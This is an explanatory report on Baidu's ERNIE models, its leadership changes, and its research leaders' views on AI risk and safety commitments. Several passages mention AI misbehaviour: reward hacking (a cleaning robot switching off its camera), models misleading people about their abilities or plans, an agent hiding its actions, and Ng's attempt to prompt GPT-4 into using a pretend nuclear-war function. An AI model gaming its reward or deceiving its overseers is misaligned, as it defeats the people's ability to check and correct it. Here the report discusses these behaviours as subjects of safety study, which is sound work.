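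The figure for ERNIE 5.0 is based on a statement by Wu Tian, a Baidu vice-president, that less than 3% of its parameters are active at a time. *Baidu releases latest version of its Ernie chatbot* (Zheng, 2026) also reports her account of the main design choice. She said most systems that handle several media use "late fusion", which processes text, images and sound separately and joins them at a late stage. ERNIE 5.0 instead learned from text, images, video and audio together in one network.

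*ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns all four media into tokens and learns to predict the next group of tokens from those before it. Its router assigns tokens to experts regardless of medium, so a picture and a sentence can use the same experts. ERNIE 4.5 had reserved some experts for text and others for images.

Wang and colleagues also trained a family of smaller models inside the large one. During a single pre-training run, the network learned to work with fewer layers, fewer experts, or fewer experts per token. A customer whose hardware has limited memory can use a smaller version without paying for a new training run.

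There is less evidence about the model's quality. Wang and colleagues call its results "strong and balanced" across media and describe it as the first publicly disclosed model of its kind to reach a trillion parameters in production. Pandaily's *Baidu Establishes Two New Large Model R&D Departments Reporting Directly to CEO* (2025) reported Baidu's statement that a preview had tied for second in the world on the text ranking of LMArena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. That ranking dates from November 2025, and competitors have released many models since.

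### Robin Li takes direct charge

On 25 November 2025, twelve days after presenting ERNIE 5.0, Baidu moved model development into two new departments. Wu Tian became head of the Foundation Model Unit, which builds the general ERNIE models. Jia Lei, a speech specialist, became head of the Applied Model Unit, which tunes models for particular businesses. Both now reported directly to Li, the chief executive, though Wang kept all his titles.

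In May 2026 Baidu placed a model committee above the two units, and it too reported to Li. Leiphone's *百度基础模型换将，这一次把牌交给年轻人* reported that Baidu described the members as young researchers with a deep understanding of large models. It also reported that Baidu had spent the first half of the year looking outside the company for someone to turn ERNIE around, and had talked to Lin Junyang, known for his work on Alibaba's Qwen models.

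The job went to Sun Tianxiang, who joined on 1 July at the age of 28 or 29 and also became a member of the committee. As a doctoral student at Fudan University, he had led work on MOSS, an open chatbot similar to ChatGPT, from training to public testing, though on a much smaller scale than ERNIE. He had then founded a start-up.

Wang Yuanlei writes that Sun replaced Wu in July. Ke Yang (2026) reports in *吴甜已离职，百度基础模型进展持续推进*, for the newspaper National Business Daily, that Wu had already stopped running the unit in May and become deputy head of Baidu Research. Both accounts can be true if the post was empty for some weeks. A Baidu public relations manager confirmed on 29 October that Wu had left the company.

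Wang Haifeng's formal position is clearer than his actual role. He was still chief technology officer in late July 2026, when he kept the chair of the committee that sets Baidu's technical strategy, according to ITBear's *百度TSC换届注入90后新力量，强化AI人才布局并完善内部培养体系* (2026). In an August commentary, Wang Yuanlei still listed him as head of Baidu Research, but argued that Li was unhappy because Wang Haifeng's technical achievements had brought in too little revenue. The changes in reporting lines are documented, but this motive is Wang Yuanlei's interpretation.

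Sun soon brought in his own people. In September, Phoenix's *百度BMU引入北美神秘大神，原DeepSeek研究员出任文心多模态负责人* (2026) reported that Wei Haoran, a former DeepSeek researcher who had joined Baidu early that year, would lead ERNIE's work on images and other media. Citing unnamed sources, it also reported that Sun had hired someone from a leading North American lab to strengthen pre-training and had introduced him to staff only by a nickname.

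### The promise and ERNIE 5.5

In August 2026 Baidu promised investors that ERNIE would return to the top tier of AI models, thereby conceding that it had dropped out. TechNode's *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026) attributes the promise to "Baidu management", while the headline of ITBear's *百度AI转型进行时* (2026) names Li as the one pushing for the return.

The first large release under Sun came on 6 November, when Baidu published the weights of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, a model that has only been pre-trained and that developers must train further before it works as an assistant. Baidu trained it on 33.5 trillion tokens, or about 120 per parameter, compared with 20 for DeepMind's Chinchilla. The comparison is rough because the ERNIE model is a mixture of experts and Chinchilla was not, but the higher ratio fits a common strategy of training a smaller model for longer so that each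 answer costs less to produce.

In Baidu's own tests, the model scored 93.3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 82.3 on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks. ChinaTechNews reported that it beat DeepSeek's comparable base model at programming but was slightly behind on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall. These comparisons are with other small, unfinished models, so they are weak evidence of how it compares with the best models.

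Baidu made a finished version, Flash Preview, available to developers on 11 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). It presented the model at its annual conference the next day. The model accepts up to a million tokens at once. Xinhua's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026) described its scores on tests of computer work as "competitive". Baidu released the model's weights on 24 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026).

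Independent usage figures are less favorable. The research firm QuestMobile counted 419 million monthly users for ByteDance's Doubao app in September 2026, 158 million for Qwen and 123 million for DeepSeek. ERNIE was missing from its top ten for June, when the tenth-place app had only 6.2 million. These rankings measure popularity rather than model quality, and they understate Baidu's reach because they cover separate AI apps and leave out people who see AI answers in Baidu's search engine.

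### Why Baidu lost its lead

The most obvious reason Baidu failed to follow up its scaling result is that it lost staff. Several of the people who had measured the scaling curves were soon working elsewhere, and two of them helped OpenAI extend the idea. But their departure cannot explain why ERNIE fell behind after 2023, because even without them Baidu launched its chatbot before its Chinese rivals did.

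A second wave of departures fits the dates better. Wang Yuanlei cites a count of 14 executives at vice-president level who left in roughly the two years from 2023, though most of the examples given ran smart speakers, advertising or self-driving cars. Wu's departure directly affected the ERNIE team but came after the decline.

Commentators disagree about whether Baidu focused too much or too little on products. Li said in July 2024 that a foundation model without applications was worthless, whether open or closed, which might suggest that he undervalued basic model work. But an unnamed industry source told Wang Yuanlei that Baidu concentrated on technology and was slow to sell it. Baidu's spending of more than 100 billion yuan on research and development over ten years does not settle the question, because it also covers projects such as self-driving cars.

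The complaint about data comes from an unnamed Baidu insider quoted by Leiphone. Baidu had regarded the material from its search engine and its publishing platform, Baijiahao, as an asset for training, but the insider said it became a burden as the company tried to build stronger models. This is plausible, because the 2017 curves show what happens when a lab adds more data of the same kind. They don't show that a large stock of weak articles would help. But nobody has published a comparison of ERNIE trained with and without that material, so the size of the effect is unknown.

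Leiphone's writer blames ERNIE's decline on slow releases, and the dates lend some support. Baidu launched ERNIE 4.0 in October 2023 and ERNIE 4.5 in March 2025, 17 months apart, with only a faster variant of 4.0 in between. DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models during that gap. Baidu has since sped up, releasing ERNIE 5.0 in January 2026, 5.1 in May and the first 5.5 models in November. Still, a long gap may be a symptom of trouble with data or management as much as a cause of the decline.

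## What Baidu's research leaders have said about AI risk

Baidu's research leaders have discussed several risks from AI, and have sometimes answered a question about one by talking about another. People can lose their jobs to software that works as intended if it does the work more cheaply. Misuse means people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance to break into computers or develop a weapon. Loss of control is the risk that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Human extinction is the worst possible result of misuse or loss of control, but someone can take either risk seriously without expecting extinction.

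### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng made his best-known remark about AI risk in February 2015, nine months after he joined Baidu. In an interview with the news site Fusion, which survives as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might colonise Mars in hundreds of years, and overcrowding and pollution might then be urgent problems there, but nobody could do anything productive about them now. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. He worried more about job losses, because machines might displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers.

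Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. That month, in *Andrew Ng, chief scientist, Chinese search giant Baidu*, Carey (2016) asked Ng what he told people who feared robots taking over. Ng replied that AI would affect many jobs and make the next decade much better, but he didn't address the fear of a takeover.

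### The argument from supervised learning

In a September 2015 Fortune interview, *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world* (Harris, 2015), Ng gave a technical reason for thinking that talk of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was overblown. He said that almost all of AI's economic value came from supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict the correct output from an input, as Deep Speech learned to predict transcripts from recordings. People learn in many other ways, including by looking at the world and finding patterns without labels, and computers could do very little of that.

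Adam Coates made a similar case in an interview with the research firm Emerj about two years into his time as lab director. He said that cars had become safer and more efficient without anyone worrying that the latest Tesla would turn into a fighting robot, and that deep learning likewise lacked the pieces for full artificial intelligence. He was less definite than Ng about dates. He said researchers were making real progress on learning without labels, but he didn't know when the breakthrough would come.

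This was an accurate description of 2015. No amount of extra audio would have taught Deep Speech to do anything but transcribe. But the argument is weak where it infers the limits of what training can produce from the form of the training. Language models also learn from pairs of X and Y, where X is the text so far and Y is the next token, which the text itself supplies.

That token might be the answer to a sum, a move in a chess game or the line of code that fixes a bug. A model that predicts all of these well has to learn some arithmetic, chess and programming. The mapping is as simple as the one Ng described, but it has to capture a very broad range of things. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different approaches and gets a higher score for the ones that work.

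Ng told Carey that deep learning could not, for example, hold a meaningful conversation. Chatbots, including Baidu's own, now do this routinely. He had also told Fusion that translation programs read far more than any person could in a lifetime and still translated worse, so human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Models still need far more text than people do. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 80 years would get through about 3.5 billion words, and Baidu trained ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base on nearly 10,000 times as many tokens. Despite this inefficiency, four models beat human experts at troubleshooting biological protocols, according to *10 key insights*, the safety organisation Concordia AI's summary of its monitoring in late 2025.

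Baidu also uses AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for its staff. According to company figures in TechNode's *Baidu's Robin Li says AI's next phase is the "intelligent organization"* (2026), the number of agents active each day rose from about 5,000 to 37,000 in a year, and together they completed more than a million tasks a week. These abilities undercut Ng's argument, which depended on such abilities being far away, but they don't show that people will lose control of AI.

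Even in 2015, a long wait for advanced AI would not have justified doing nothing. If safety methods take 20 years to develop and the systems that need them arrive in 15, the work should have started five years ago. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, changed Ng's comparison to one in which humanity is already trying to move to Mars with no plan for what to breathe there. The timing matters more if AI starts to improve itself, because there could be little time between the first clear warning and the danger. Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (2026) describes leading developers racing towards AI that builds its own successors without human help, which experts consider a severe risk to human control.

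Ng's better point was that he didn't know how to work productively on such a distant problem. Much early writing on superintelligence was indeed about imagined designs that look little like today's language models. Sixteen months after the Fusion interview, a former member of Ng's staff published an answer to his point.

### Amodei and Zhang Yaqin

Dario Amodei had left Baidu for Google when he and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. They chose problems that researchers could study on existing machine learning systems. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that gets points for seeing no mess can switch off its camera. The robot can do this without malice or consciousness, which were the subjects of Ng's earlier remarks that he saw no path for software to turn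 evil and that sentience was not in sight. Another problem was how to oversee a system when people can check only a small part of its work. The paper was about accidents in general and did not include a forecast of extinction.

Amodei has since gone further. In 2025 he put the chance that AI goes really badly at 25%, and warned that it could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He also runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable systems. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic a C+, the best grade of seven firms. A year later, reviewers in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticised Anthropic and three competitors for weakening or dropping promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached agreed danger limits.

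Zhang Yaqin was Baidu's president until 2019. In May 2023, after he had left the company, he and Amodei both signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in the journal Science in 2024, Zhang, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Zhang also sits on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, whose research topics include ways to interrupt AI systems and keep them under human oversight.

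### Ng on extinction and regulation

Ng did not come to share their view. In 2023 he discussed the risks with Hinton, and they agreed that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus. But that October he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction to bring about laws that would burden open-source competitors.

In December 2023, Andrew Ng described an experiment in which he gave GPT-4 access to a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, told it to cut carbon emissions, and tried several prompts to get it to use the function. GPT-4 chose milder options, such as a publicity campaign. This is some evidence that the model's safety training worked on a crude request, but weak evidence about loss of control, because the model had little to gain, no long task to pursue, and an option that was obviously catastrophic.

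Ng wants governments to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. In 2024 he compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender or a bomb, while opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Ng supported a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws and regretted that the Senate removed it. The motor comparison works reasonably well for misuse, where someone has to choose to build the bomb, but badly for loss of control, where the danger comes from how the model itself behaves, possibly in several products at once.

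His complaint about motives may be true of some companies, but it doesn't answer the argument that AI is a risk. Zhang had no AI model company to protect when he signed the extinction statement, and Hinton had just left Google.

### Robin Li, from Boao to the intelligent organisation

Li raised superintelligence in March 2015, when he interviewed Elon Musk and Bill Gates at the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the Chinese island of Hainan. He put Ng's Mars comparison to Musk, who rejected it. Musk compared AI to nuclear research, where releasing energy is easier than containing it, and wanted far more work on safety. Gates also thought the problem was serious and said he couldn't understand people who saw no challenge in it. Li was asking the questions, so the exchange is weak evidence of his own opinion.

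In May 2018, Robin Li proposed four ethical principles for AI at a conference in Guiyang. The first and highest was that AI must be safe and controllable. The others were equal access to the technology, helping people to grow rather than replacing them, and giving them more freedom. His example of the first principle was a self-driving car that hackers turn into a weapon. This is an example of misuse, so "controllable" did not mainly refer to a system escaping its owner's control.

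By 2023 Li had shifted his emphasis to speed. The Chinese government had made Baidu a leader of its task force on standards for large language models, and Li told TIME that the group's mood had "morphed into a more build-than-regulate mindset". He was hopeful that Baidu would soon be able to offer its services widely.

Li set out his position most fully in a November 2025 interview with Campbell for *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (2026). He wanted guardrails, but said that regulators should stay half a step behind the technology and watch how it develops before writing rules, because rules written in advance act as "a speed bump for innovation". He added that regulators could hardly understand the models better than the people who build them.

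This approach suits harms that are visible and reversible. If a robotaxi brakes too late, a city can suspend the service and change the rules. But if a failure can't be undone, a rule written afterward comes too late to prevent it. Li also told Campbell that a year earlier he couldn't have imagined how powerful AI would look by then. Regulators will struggle to stay only half a step behind if even the head of an AI company can't predict a year of progress.

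He doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the sense of one model that beats everyone at everything, would ever exist, and said he didn't think about it much. His doubt is reasonable under that definition, but an AI wouldn't have to be the best at everything for people to lose control of it. An agent that was good at hacking and hiding its actions could be hard to stop even if it wrote poor sales scripts.

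He discusses job losses more concretely than any other AI risk. He expected AI to reduce employment in the near term and create more work later, and mentioned data-labelling centres that Baidu had helped cities set up, which employ thousands of people. In November 2026 he predicted that jobs would increasingly divide into "builders", who make products, and "sellers", whose work depends on communication and trust. A few days later, at a business summit in Shenzhen, he warned of a risk to investors. He said the most urgent task was to find uses of AI that raise companies' revenue and profits, and that talk of an AI bubble could otherwise come true, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026).

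### What Baidu has promised

In October 2018 Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, a mostly American group that develops good practices for AI. The Verge (2018) reported that members made no legally binding promises but had to "believe in and endeavor to uphold" eight tenets. Baidu left in 2020, as relations between the United States and China worsened.

Baidu's main commitment since then is the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which it signed that December as one of 17 companies. The signatories promised to name a leader responsible for safety, have experts attack their models before each release to find weaknesses, take suitable precautions with open-source models, and tell the public about their models' limits and risks. On loss of control, they promised only to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.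 The text sets no level of danger at which a company must stop.

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compared this text with the commitments 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both include testing for severe threats and openness about what models can do. But the Seoul text centres on red lines, which are levels of risk that a company must define in advance, along with its response if a model reaches them. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. Singer also thought the Chinese promises could matter because CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, had announced them, and because earlier pledges from the same alliance had foreshadowed regulation.

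Secrss (2025) reported that CAICT and several partners released a new version in July 2025 that added the prevention of risks from the most advanced AI. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was missing from this second round and that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul text had yet fulfilled it.

Companies usually put their red lines in a published safety framework, which names the severe risks they test for and how they will respond. At least 12 companies had one by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Most frameworks cover two to four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that few companies explain why they leave out other risks. Baidu does not appear to have published such a framework. Z.AI has gone further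 than Baidu, as its staff and Concordia AI set out a framework for models with downloadable weights in November 2026, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

Such a framework would be useful at Baidu, which now releases weights too. Baidu can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and they can train away its refusals. ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base had only been pre-trained, so much of the safety work was left to whoever finished training it.

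### Wang, Sun and the testing of ERNIE

The people who build ERNIE have said less publicly about risk than Li has. Wang Haifeng is the first author of the ERNIE 5.0 report, whose abstract covers the model's design, training and performance but not safety tests. The abstract is too short to show whether Baidu ran any, and it isn't evidence of Wang's views on loss of control. Sun Tianxiang's earlier chatbot, MOSS, was trained partly on conversations designed to make it harmless as well as helpful. That training addresses misuse and offensive answers but doesn't show what he thinks about more capable systems.

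Several prominent outside assessments give no figures for ERNIE. The Future of Life Institute graded seven firms in 2025, including two Chinese ones, Zhipu and DeepSeek, which both got an F. That July, CAICT published risk ratings for 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. CAICT has also tested other models without naming them, so it may have tested ERNIE.

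Concordia AI monitors models from 15 developers for risks of misuse and loss of control, combining scores for dangerous abilities and for safeguards into a risk index. In the year to late 2025, the highest index for loss of control rose by 50%, compared with 38% for biological risks and 31% for cyberattacks. The evidence on loss of control includes an honesty test, because a model that misleads people about its abilities or plans is harder to supervise. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on this test, and 30% scored below 50. The published highlights mention Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Hunyuan and DeepSeek, but not ERNIE.

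According to Concordia AI's later updates, listed in its *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse improved in early 2026 while safety against loss of control stagnated. Without comparable scores for ERNIE, outsiders cannot tell whether Baidu's models follow that pattern.
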